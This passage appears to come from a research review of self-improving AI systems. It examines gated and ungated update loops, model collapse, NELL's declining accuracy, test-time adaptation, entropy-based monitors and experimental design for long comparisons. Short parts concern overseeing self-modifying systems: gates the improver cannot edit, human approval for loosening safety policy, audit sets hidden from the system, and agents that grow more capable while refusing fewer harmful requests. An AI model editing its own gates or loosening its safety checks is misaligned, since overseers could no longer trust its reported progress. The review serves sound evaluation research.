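Song and colleagues also tested replacing 5% of each round's data with fresh, verified programs from outside the loop. After five rounds, the model kept 18% of its starting score with both the outside programs and an execution filter, 25% with only the filter, and 36% with neither. The paper gives a single figure for each arm, so the apparent harm from grounding and gating could be due to chance. A large benefit from the outside programs was also unlikely in five rounds. By the weighted-average formula for mixing in outside data, a constant 5% share closes only about 23% of the gap in that time.

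They also made the compile gate less reliable by reversing some of its decisions at random. The table gives the share of its starting score that Qwen2.5-Coder kept on HumanEval and MBPP, the original versions of the two main tests:

| Decisions reversed | HumanEval score kept | MBPP score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 21% |
| 5% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 26% | 5% |

On HumanEval, the gate with the most errors had the best result, although more errors should do more damage if gate errors drove the decline. Song and colleagues conclude that the loop is sensitive to how well the gate is calibrated, but ordinary variation between runs would explain the pattern at least as well. The runs also seem to have differed in some other way. Reversing 5% of decisions can change the acceptance rate by at most five percentage points, but the reported rate fell from 100% to 53.5%.

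### Skills that must pass a test

Agents whose weights stay fixed allow a cleaner comparison. In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks up results and enters medication orders in a simulated hospital record system. The agent starts with an empty library of skills, which are short written instructions for particular situations. After each batch of 48 practice tasks, the same model studies the failures and proposes up to four edits to the library, each of which adds, changes or removes one skill.

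The gate tries each edit on 36 earlier tasks, about half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It accepts the best edit if two conditions hold:

1. The edit fixes more failures than it causes, compared with a fresh run of the current library.
2. It breaks no more of the previously passed tasks than the current library does.

Moll and colleagues switched parts of this procedure off, using the open model gpt-oss-120b and a benchmark called MedAgentBench. The table gives accuracy on 64 test tasks, with the standard deviation across random seeds:

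| Treatment of proposed edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No skills at all | 40.6% ± 3.9 |
| One proposal, always accepted | 40.1% ± 11.3 |
| Up to four proposals, all accepted | 63.5% ± 3.9 |
| Up to four tested, one accepted at random | 67.2% ± 10.2 |
| Up to four tested, the model's favourite accepted | 70.8% ± 14.0 |
| One tested, accepted if it passes | 73.4% ± 23.1 |
| Up to four tested, the best accepted if it passes | 88.8% ± 5.8 |

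Testing takes a lot of computation, and the full method makes about 3.7 times as many model calls per batch as a simple memory. Computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because the arms that ran all the tests but ignored the scores finished 18 to 22 points behind the arm that used them. Grounding explains less of the gap than it might in other studies, because the model also saw the expected answers to failed tasks in the ungated arms.

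The ungated skill library did not cause a decline. With one proposal per batch, the agent ended where it would have been with no skills, and with up to four proposals it ended well ahead. A simpler ungated method, which added a correction note to memory for every failure, did harm on average. Its accuracy was 34.4%, about six points below the agent with no notes. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gap was ten points.

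Moll and colleagues then added their gate to that method and four other learning methods. With one proposal per update, all five improved on familiar kinds of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. On kinds of task the agent had never practised, their average change was −0.1 points, while the skill library improved from 27.2% to 50.9%. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to the library's small size and to the ability to revise or delete skills. So a gate's benefit depends partly on the learning method it is added to. It also depends on the task, since the full method added only 0.9 points on open-ended operating-system tasks.

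These runs are short, with ten batches each, and the way the final agent was chosen could hide a decline. In every arm, the researchers measured accuracy on separate validation tasks after each pass through the practice set, then restored the best-scoring version at the end. The arms without a gate on edits therefore still had a gate on the final version, and an agent that peaked early and then declined would be judged by its best version. In a longer run of ten passes, with one seed per method, the gated agent stayed above 85% on the validation tasks from the third pass onwards, while the accuracy of one ungated method swung by more than 20 points between neighbouring passes.

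### Agents that remember everything

An agent's memory is a simple place to test a sample gate, because the agent can store either every result or only some of them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested both approaches on three agents, each for 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. One agent writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieves one to four similar cases from memory and uses them as examples.

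All the arms for a given agent began with the same 100 or 180 stored cases. The fixed arm added nothing. The others added every result, the results that a language model judged to be good, or the results that agreed with the true answer. The table gives the success rates:

| Agent | Fixed memory | Store everything | Store what a model approves | Store what matches the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
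| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, and the third did the same either way. The driving agent scored 37.0% with the model-judged gate and 32.5% when it stored everything. Without the fixed arm, the gate would look like a success, although the agent did better with no new memories.

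Xiong and colleagues also tested whether errors compounded. When a retrieved case closely resembles the current task, the agent tends to copy its solution, including any mistake, and may then store the copy. They repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored solutions with the true ones. The gap between the ordinary and corrected runs widened over time when the agent stored everything, and also when a model chose what to store. The gap closed when the gate was based on true answers. This is unusually direct evidence that errors can lead to later errors and that a good gate can interrupt this.

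A second gate deleted an old memory if the agent had retrieved it several times with poor results on average. When those results were judged against true answers, deletion raised the success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. But an unreliable gate can be worse than none. When a model judged the results, deletion lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, about seven percentage points below that of the agent that stored everything and deleted nothing.

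The gate based on true answers stands in for a careful human reviewer. It uses information that the store-everything arm never receives, so its advantage reflects both gating and access to the true answers. The study reports only one score per arm, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

### Gated runs without an ungated arm

Two other projects ran a gated loop but never ran the same loop without its gate. Nakajima's system repairs an agent that answers questions about long chat histories, mostly by editing the agent's instructions for reading them. Each of five runs used 50 questions to develop repairs and 100 held-out questions to decide which repairs to keep. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 percentage points.

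The held-out gate contributed little to most of those gains. The system proposed 44 repairs across the five runs. One failed a basic code check and 27 failed on the development questions. The held-out gate rejected only 2 of the remaining 16. In three of the runs it rejected none, so those runs would have had the same results without it.

The weakest run also shows that a gated loop can lose most of its gains. It was 9 points ahead after its third change to the reading instructions, but only 1 point ahead after two more accepted changes. The strongest run ended with the best score of the series after four accepted changes. One useful repair told the agent to use the latest value when two conversations disagreed, but it also made the agent fail a question about how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes. All of these scores come from the same 100 questions that the gate used for its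 decisions, so they probably overstate the gains.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) proposes that developers write the acceptance tests for each new capability before they build it. Every later release must also satisfy a fixed set of safety rules. In Soni's system, the improver can make its own safety policy stricter without approval, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. This prevents the policy from gradually becoming more permissive, although a system left alone under such a rule could become too cautious to be useful.

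For changes to the system's abilities, the gate requires a strict gain in verified accuracy, and the improver can't edit the gate. Soni checked a simplified model of this gate on all 72 possible inputs and confirmed that the checker caught five deliberately broken versions. Those checks show that the gate's logic follows its rules, but not that the accuracy test measures what people care about.

In a live run, a small model's score on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after it adopted a strategy it had proposed itself. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered accuracy. Soni argues that a naive gate would have accepted both, but did not run a loop with such a gate. On tasks that a capable model could already do, the gate accepted nothing. The rise to 70% comes from a single run, and Soni acknowledges that all the results come from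 the project's own tests.

The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which compare it with versions that lack one of its parts, come closer to a test of ungated learning. One version keeps no archive of older agents and always edits its latest agent, and it improves much less than the full system. Without the archive, the system cannot return to an agent from before a bad edit, though this is not the same as removing a gate.

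### What each study can show

| Study | Comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | No gate, two external gates and two self-gates; five rounds on four models | Gates that ignore correctness can fail to stop a decline | Whether a correctness gate would stop it, or how much of the decline came from the training recipe |
| Moll and colleagues | Gate on and off; ten batches, with several seeds | A gate's decisions can raise accuracy beyond what the extra computation does | Whether the last version declined, because each run restored its best one |
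| Xiong and colleagues | Fixed memory, full storage and two gates; 1,200 to 2,392 tasks on three agents | Storing everything can be worse than learning nothing, and a poor gate can be worse than none | How much of the best gate's advantage comes from access to true answers |
| Nakajima | Gated loop only; five runs | A gated loop can gain and then slip back | What the loop would do without a gate, or how large the gains are on fresh questions |
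| Soni | Gated loop only; one run | A gate can accept a large improvement and reject two bad candidates | Whether the result would repeat or last, or what an ungated loop would have done |

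## Declines that appear late or that standard scores miss

Five rounds or ten batches are too few to tell a stable system from one that declines slowly or improves for a while and then fails. A web-reading program from 2010 and image classifiers that adapt while in use have been run for much longer, and in both cases the results looked good at first but not later.

### A program that learned from its own reading

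In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which read web pages around the clock and collected facts from them. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. NELL began with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories, such as cities, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. It learned phrases that tended to surround the examples, used those phrases to find new examples, and used the new examples to learn more phrases.

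NELL's self-gate rejected any fact that clashed with one it had already accepted. It accepted any other fact if one of NELL's four learning components was more than 90% confident in it, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The components then retrained on the accepted facts, which NELL never removed. People checked only the general rules that one component inferred, which took a few minutes.

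After 66 rounds, NELL had accepted 242,453 facts. Human judges checked 100 randomly chosen facts from each third of the run. The last column combines the three periods, weighting each by the number of facts accepted in it.

| Rounds | New facts that were right | All facts so far that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 90% | 90% |
| 23–44 | 71% | 81% |
| 45–66 | 57% | 74% |

Accuracy falls more slowly across the whole collection than among new facts because the collection still includes the earlier, more accurate ones. By the last period, 43% of new facts were wrong, compared with 26% of the whole collection.

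Some of NELL's mistakes led to others. It had correctly learned that cookies are baked goods. From text about web browsers, it then learned that "X are enabled in" was a phrase about baked goods, and so it proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. A second component, which classified names by their spelling, gave the same label because the name ended in "cookies". The gate counted the match as extra evidence, although both components had made the same mistake.

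Carlson and colleagues attribute the decline both to NELL becoming worse at reading and to the easiest facts coming first, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The decline also varied by category. In samples of 25 facts per period, precision (the share of accepted facts that were right) stayed between 96% and 100% for scientists but fell from 40% to 20% to zero for card games, as NELL picked up spam from online casinos.

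NELL showed the same split after six months. According to a project page quoted by History of Information, precision was 90–99% for three quarters of the categories and relations, but only 25–60% for many of the others. In June 2010 the team began correcting NELL. Every few weeks, people spent about five minutes on each category and relation, marking the most obvious errors, and NELL trained on the corrections. A spot check in July put average precision at about 87%, up from 71%. Some of that rise may come from fixing the marked errors, not from better reading.

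The team later tested saved versions of NELL from different dates on the same reading task, so easy facts could no longer give the early versions an advantage. Accuracy improved between 2010 and 2016. But people had started correcting NELL before the oldest of these versions was saved, and the team added new learning methods during those years. No uncorrected copy ran alongside it, so nobody knows how far NELL would have declined on its own.

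### Classifiers that adapt to their own predictions

An image classifier trained on clear photographs does badly on noisy or blurred ones. In test-time adaptation, the classifier keeps adjusting its weights while in use, based on its own predictions, with no correct answers to learn from. One method, Tent, makes the classifier more confident in whatever it predicts, much like the confidence rewards for language models.

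In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test of such methods with 7.5 million images, compared with 750,000 in the usual test. The type of damage to the images changes gradually, but the difficulty for an unadapted classifier stays constant. They counted an adapted classifier as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same classifier without adaptation. The table gives average accuracy over whole runs for ResNet-50, a standard classifier.

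| Method | Short test | Long test, easy | Long test, medium | Long test, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA gates itself by learning only from predictions that are confident and unlike its average output. On the short test it more than doubled the unadapted classifier's accuracy and showed no sign of trouble, but it collapsed almost completely on the medium and hard versions of the long test. CoTTA's accuracy was already falling in the short test, which ended too soon to show whether it would level off.

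EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. It avoided collapse in all of these runs. But with a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, it averaged 38.5% on the medium test, against 42.0% for the same classifier left unchanged.

RDumb uses ETA's training rule and returns the classifier to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It beat every other method in the table. The resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA peaks after about 200 steps and then declines more slowly than it improved. Unlike a gate, a reset discards good and bad changes alike, so it would suit a system poorly if its improvements took months to learn. Resets don't guarantee stability either. On the hard test with another transformer, RDumb averaged 8.0%, below the unadapted classifier's 9.3%.

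The best reset interval also varies between methods. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a different method averaged 7.7% accuracy on the long test when reset every 1,000 steps and 35.9% when reset every 20,000. Resetting the classifier when a rule indicated that collapse was approaching gave 38.3%.

Another common remedy uses two copies of the classifier. A teacher labels the images, and a student learns from the labels. The teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

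new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

After n steps, the original weights make up βⁿ of this average. That share halves about every 690 steps with the usual β of 0.999, and about every 6,900 steps with 0.9999. A slower average therefore delays the student's errors but doesn't stop them from reaching the teacher.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares averaged teachers with a frozen teacher, whose weights never change. With one training method, the averaged teacher scored 35.5% and the frozen teacher 35.4% after a single pass through the test images. Over 20 passes, the averaged teacher's mean score was 22.1% and the frozen teacher's was 36.9%. In another comparison, an averaged teacher with a β of 0.9999 beat the frozen teacher over 20 passes but fell far behind it over 100, so even someone relying on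 the 20-pass test would have picked the wrong method.

### Warning signs in a language model

Long tests take a lot of time and compute, so a sign of decline that appears before the score falls would help. Zhang (2026) argues in *Silent Collapse* that such signs exist. The main experiment repeatedly retrained a small language model on simple children's stories, with the model's own text making up 25% of the training data in round 1, 50% in round 2, 75% in round 3 and 100% from round 4. The model generated this text with settings that favour likely words, which narrow the output faster than sampling error alone.

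Zhang tracked perplexity on real text held out from training (lower is better) and entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token, averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the model's guesses are right, so a model that is confident and wrong has low entropy and high perplexity.

Over five runs, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of round 4. Zhang counts perplexity as broken when it rises to more than five times its previous best and never recovers, which happened at a median of round 6. The two-round gap is the proposed warning time. Zhang reports that the entropy signal came first in all five runs, but the quartiles given are rounds 4 and 6 for the signal, and both are round 6 for the break. With only five runs, those quartiles mean that the signal came no earlier than the break in at least one run.

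The schedule for removing real text may explain some of the timing. The median run lost half its entropy in the first round without real text, and its perplexity worsened sharply two rounds later.

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. One arm had no protection, another always included 10% real text, and a third used a monitor that reduced the share of synthetic text as entropy fell. Each cell gives entropy, then perplexity:

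| Round | No protection | 10% real text | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 / 25.7 | 2.15 / 27.8 | 3.07 / 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 / 23.0 | 1.69 / 32.9 | 2.80 / 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 / 25.2 | 1.71 / 34.0 | 2.63 / 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 / 50.1 | 1.79 / 33.8 | 2.51 / 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 / 130.0 | 1.98 / 31.9 | 2.55 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 208.0 | 2.21 / 29.7 | 2.46 / 21.0 |

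In the unprotected arm, perplexity improved for two rounds while entropy fell by a quarter. Anyone who stopped at round 2 and checked only perplexity would have judged the loop a success. By round 10, the model's perplexity on real text was 208, even though it was only about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The warning time depends heavily on the thresholds. By Zhang's definitions, the entropy signal came in round 4, when entropy halved, and the break came in round 7. But perplexity was 10% above its best in round 3 and more than double its best in round 4, so an alarm set at a 9% rise in perplexity would have gone off one round before the entropy signal.

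Halved entropy was also a false alarm in the arm with 10% real text. Entropy halved there in round 2, two rounds earlier than in the arm that collapsed, but perplexity never rose above 34. A smaller fall in entropy is no better as a signal, because the unprotected and monitored arms had identical results in round 1. If the GPT-2 runs followed the same schedule as the story runs, both arms trained on 75% real text in that round. Ordinary training on real text would lower both perplexity and entropy.

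The monitored arm's perplexity fell to 20.0 in round 8 but was back at 21.0 in round 10, the last round. That rise could be chance or the start of a slow decline, and the run was too short to tell which.

### Repairs and controls

Zhang also argues that a model becomes harder to repair before its score worsens sharply. To test this, Zhang took versions from four rounds of one run on the children's stories and trained each further on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. The table gives perplexity after the repair.

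| Version from | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Round 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Round 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Round 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the weakest repair, the versions from rounds 6 and 8 ended much worse than the earlier ones. The strongest repair brought all four to a similar level, so the later versions needed more real text, more training or both. But the round 4 version recovered better than the round 2 version at every repair strength. Repair became harder only by round 6, when perplexity had typically already deteriorated, so the test gives little support for recoverability as an early sign of decline. The repair may have harmed the less degraded versions because it used mostly synthetic text. The round 2 version ended at 41 or higher, while story models in the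 protected arms finished between 11 and 14.

Those protected arms also served as controls for the monitor. The monitor multiplies the planned share of synthetic text by the square of the remaining fraction of entropy, with a minimum of 0.2. For example, if entropy is at 70% of its starting value, the monitor cuts the share to 49% of the plan. One control applied the monitor's settings in random order, and two others kept the synthetic share constant.

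| Arm | Average share of synthetic text | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 89% | 189 million |
| Monitor | 27% | 11.9 ± 0.1 |
| Monitor's settings, shuffled | 29% | 11.6 ± 1.1 |
| Constant share of 50% | 50% | 13.7 ± 0.1 |
| Constant share of 27% | 27% | 10.9 ± 0.2 |

None of the protected arms collapsed. Shuffling the settings did not worsen average perplexity, although results varied more between runs. This suggests that the timing of the entropy signal did not matter. The constant share of 27%, chosen to match the monitor's average, did slightly better than the monitor. The most likely explanation is that all of these loops were stable because they used less synthetic text.

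Zhang replies that nobody could have known the right constant share in advance, and that a monitor could adapt if the quality of the data changed. But none of the paper's experiments vary data quality, and the 50% arm avoided collapse without hindsight. In this set-up, a synthetic share of zero means all real text, so the monitored loop apparently trained on about 73% real text. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang's claim that the method needs no continued access to real data beyond a small fixed set of examples.

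### Which signs came first

The evidence for an early fall is strongest for entropy, but entropy also falls when a model learns something and rightly becomes more certain. Zhang's five unprotected story runs all collapsed, so we can't tell from them how often entropy halves in a loop that stays healthy. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026), which proposes the same kind of monitor, leaves open the question of when such internal signals are informative enough to rely on.

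In a longer experiment, reported in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put a mathematics model through 15 rounds of self-training. Its accuracy rose to 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The entropy of the model's choices, the spread of its rewards and two measures of repetitive wording all fluctuated, but none gave useful warning of the decline.

Loss of rare cases should come early in theory, because a word or method that disappears from the training data may never return. The experiments support this less clearly. When Zhang had an image classifier train on its own labels for 25 rounds, entropy fell before accuracy did, but coverage of poorly represented classes often eroded later. Wang and colleagues counted the different correct solutions that their model found in eight attempts at each problem:

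| Round | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Variety was almost unchanged at the peak and then shrank along with accuracy. Fewer rare outputs can also be a good sign, as when a model stops making unusual spelling mistakes. The last column avoids that confusion by counting only correct rare outputs, but in this run that count gave hardly any advance notice.

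Wang and colleagues' own signal did better. They fit a small language model to one round's training data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. In all six self-training methods they tested, this difference, which they call learnable information gain, fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of the accuracy obtained by choosing the best version in hindsight.

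A low gain does not show that harm has begun, since accuracy was still rising when the alarm went off. The gain can also miss drift. With a perfect fit, it equals the divergence between the two rounds' data (a measure of how much they differ) plus the change in entropy. The model that used three methods equally often came to use one of them 90% of the time. If that shift happened in a single round, the divergence would be about one bit and entropy would fall by the same amount, so the gain would be exactly zero, the same as for a model that had not changed.

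Growing weights are a poor warning of a collapse in accuracy. Press and colleagues found that a classifier's weights kept growing when they removed the resets, but grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

Some declines also leave little time to react. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, with a reward from an external grader. In one run, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step training periods, in which the drop typically began around step 17. A gate that tested the model only at the end of each period came too late to prevent the drop. Lin also tried a rule that monitored the model within each period, carried forward the best version and shortened the next period accordingly. This raised the average final score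 from 11.8% to 22.2%, though Lin tested the rule in only three runs.

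## How to design a long comparison and read its result

A direct test of the hypothesis would start many runs from the same saved version of a system and vary only the rule for keeping changes. Suppose the system is an agent that answers 70% of questions correctly and proposes one change to itself in each of 50 rounds. Six arms cover the main possibilities:

| Arm | Which changes it keeps | Why include it |
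|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | None | Measures how much scores move when nothing is learning |
| No gate | All | Tests whether unchecked changes cause a decline |
| Random gate | As many as the external gate, chosen by chance | Separates changing less from choosing better |
| Self-gate | Those the current version approves | Tests a gate that changes with the system |
| External gate | Those that pass fixed tests | Tests a gate that does not change with the system |
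| Periodic reset | All, but it returns to the original version every ten rounds | Tests whether it is enough to stop changes from piling up |

The frozen arm matters because conditions can change during a long run. Tasks may get harder, or a software update may break a tool, and the resulting drop in scores would look like a decline in the system itself.

An agent can also improve without learning, by keeping its files from one task to the next. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects with three arms. The first wiped the agent's files and memory before every task, the second kept them but switched off learning, and the third kept them and allowed learning. On tasks about facts and rules, the OpenCode agent, running on GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 45.3, 81.7 and 87.0 out of 100 in the three arms, respectively. Keeping the files and memory accounted for 36.4 points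 of the 41.7-point improvement.

Their results also contain an accidental check on noise. Another agent, DeepSeek Harness, had no learning mechanism switched on in any arm, so the learning setting should have made no difference. Yet on tasks that required practical skills, it scored 72.9 with learning off and 80.6 with learning supposedly on. Changes to the software between runs may explain part of the gap, but without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it was chance.

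All the arms also need the same outside information, so the ungated agent should see the test results when it proposes its next change, even though it keeps every change.

### A gate also reduces change

A gate that accepts one proposal in five leaves the system with a fifth as many changes, which can make it look stable even if the gate has no idea which changes are good. Suppose the average proposal lowers the true score by 0.2 points. Over 50 rounds, the arms might look like this:

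| Arm | Changes accepted | Change in true score | Per round | Per accepted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | −10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Random gate | 10 | −2 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| External gate that can't tell good from bad | 10 | −2 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| External gate that can | 10 | +3 | +0.06 | +0.30 |

The useless gate appears to cut the rate of decline by 80% when results are plotted by round, but it makes no difference when they are plotted by accepted update. Comparing it with the random gate leads to the same conclusion without replotting, because both gates lose exactly the same amount.

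Gates differ a lot in how much change they allow. In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026), making the gate stricter cut the average number of accepted changes in ten rounds from 2.7 to 0.7. In one experiment in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), ten rounds produced six accepted versions. The paper numbers these versions by order of acceptance, so a reader who takes "Version 6" to mean round 6 would overestimate the speed of change.

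Experimenters can match the random gate to the external one by pairing their runs. If the external gate accepts changes in rounds 3, 9 and 14, the random gate in the paired run accepts whatever its own agent proposes in those rounds. *Precision on Demand* (2026) defines a similar control for a gate that controls when a small model calculates at higher precision. The control switches to higher precision at random, but as often as the gate does.

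Two systems that accept the same number of changes may still differ in the size of those changes. An external gate may accept mostly small edits, so the system would change more slowly even at the same acceptance rate. Recording how many answers each accepted change alters makes it possible to compare changes of similar size.

A long comparison needs results plotted both per round and per accepted update. The plot per round shows how an agent will behave over time, which matters to someone deciding whether to leave it running for a year. The plot per accepted update shows whether the gate accepts good updates, but it compares systems after different numbers of rounds. A gate that accepts one proposal in five needs 250 rounds to reach 50 updates, and by then the easy improvements may be gone.

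### Matching data and compute

A sample gate also changes the amount of training data, which causes a similar problem. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training a model on all 7,100 records of another model's work with training it on only the 3,500 that passed a check. The filtered set scored higher, 55.4 against 53.2, and extra data can't explain the advantage because that set was about half the size. If it had scored lower, it would have been unclear whether the filter selected poor records or left too little data.

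Song and colleagues avoided this problem by training every arm on 5,000 programs per round. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) compares filters that each discard the same share of the data. Adding an arm that discards the same share at random would isolate the effect of having less data.

Gates also use compute, both to run tests and to replace rejected proposals. One solution is to have every arm generate the same number of proposals and run the same tests, with the ungated and random arms ignoring the results, much as in some of Moll and colleagues' arms. This isolates the value of the gate's decisions. An engineer with a fixed budget may instead want to know whether the money would do more good elsewhere. For that comparison, the ungated arm should use the money it saves on testing for more or better proposals.

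Rejected changes are worth testing too. *TimeEvo* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing data that vary over time, scores how the agent would have performed with a rejected change but does not use that score in any decision. With such scores for both accepted and rejected changes, experimenters can estimate how often the gate accepts a harmful change and how often it rejects a helpful one.

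### What to measure

The main measurement should come from an audit set, which neither the system nor its gate ever uses. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how far a gate's score can drift from accuracy on unused questions. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and a greedy gate scored them on a fixed set of questions. By the end, the score on a 16-question set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions in the set, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

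No result from the audit set should reach the system, even indirectly. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks that each occupy an agent for at least 12 hours, saves the agent's work at fixed intervals and scores it on hidden tests without showing the agent the result. *CineForge* (2026), which describes a self-improving video generator, disables all writing to memory and policy during evaluation so the agent cannot learn from the test. Experimenters can also save every version and run the whole audit after the last round, when the results can no longer influence the loop.

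The audit should test the version in use at each round. *EdgeBench* plots each agent's best score so far, which can never fall. That is reasonable for studying how quickly agents improve, but the curve would stay flat even if an agent lost everything it had learned.

An average can hide losses even on a good audit set. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. The experiment therefore needs a fixed set of tasks that the original system could do, with gains and losses reported separately. *SAGE* (2026) tracks regressions for this reason.

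Safety needs its own tests, including harmful requests that the system should refuse, because an agent can complete more tasks while refusing fewer harmful requests. Variety among correct answers is also worth recording. About every 25 rounds, a much larger test can include harder tasks, longer time limits and abilities that the regular test leaves out.

The choice of tasks can reverse the result of a comparison. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' experiment, one agent averaged only 1.2 points higher with learning than without it over all 144 skill tasks, but 13.3 points higher on the 30 tasks that tested each skill at the end. Another agent scored 0.9 points higher with learning overall, but 1.0 point lower on the final tasks. Without repeated runs, these figures can't establish the effect of learning, but they show why researchers have to choose the main measurement before the experiment starts.

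### Fixing the margin and the horizon

The margin should be the largest loss that would not matter in practice. The horizon is the number of rounds the claim covers, and the result may not hold for a longer run.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy but advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than having a person review it. A safety metric will usually need a smaller margin than general accuracy.

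An experimenter who chooses the horizon after seeing the results can easily pick a flattering stopping point. In the experiment with 144 skill tasks, the learning agent was 4.3 points ahead of the non-learning one a quarter of the way through, 4.7 behind halfway through and 1.2 ahead at the end.

The lengths of published studies are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists studies that lasted 15 self-edits, 20 or 40 rounds of experience, two training cycles and 100 search steps. One training cycle may change a system more than 100 small edits to its prompt. A report should therefore state the number of rounds, how many changes the system accepted and how much data it processed.

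The starting success rate must be far enough from 0% and 100% that the system has room to decline or improve. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) flags any run that starts below 10% or above 80%.

An experiment that counts collapses needs to define how long a score must stay low to count as one. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of robots that keep learning while they work, some tasks fell below the collapse threshold and later recovered. A definition based on a single low score would have counted those as permanent failures.

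Preregistration, or writing all this down in advance, guards against reading too much into early results. Hu and Tang first ran exploratory experiments with three random seeds. In these, agents got worse under a greedy gate when no real improvement was available, as ZayxShawn had reported. When Hu and Tang ran a preregistered experiment with eight seeds, the decline did not reappear.

### Identical runs can end far apart

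In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much results vary when the same agent learns from the same tasks more than once. The agents used websites to find information and complete tasks, and two methods had them write notes to help with later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saved step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saved more general lessons from successes and failures. The study ran each method, and an agent with no memory, three times on three collections of web tasks.

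The collections cover 12 kinds of task, which gives 24 comparisons between a learning agent and the agent without memory. The learning agent's results varied more between runs in 17 of them, or 71%. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for sharing code, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. The largest gap for any kind of task was 10.4 points.

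Three runs give a very rough estimate of variation, so for any one kind of task, chance alone could easily make one standard deviation several times as large as the other. The 10.4-point gap is also a difference of only five tasks out of 48. The pattern across all 24 comparisons is more convincing than any single one, although the comparisons are not fully independent because both learning methods share the same baseline.

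One source of the variation was visible in the agents' notes. When a map website failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with a formula. The estimate was occasionally right, so the agent saved the method and used it again. Whether this happened depended on chance, and the earlier it happened, the more often the agent reused the method. Two runs that began identically could therefore come to rely on different methods.

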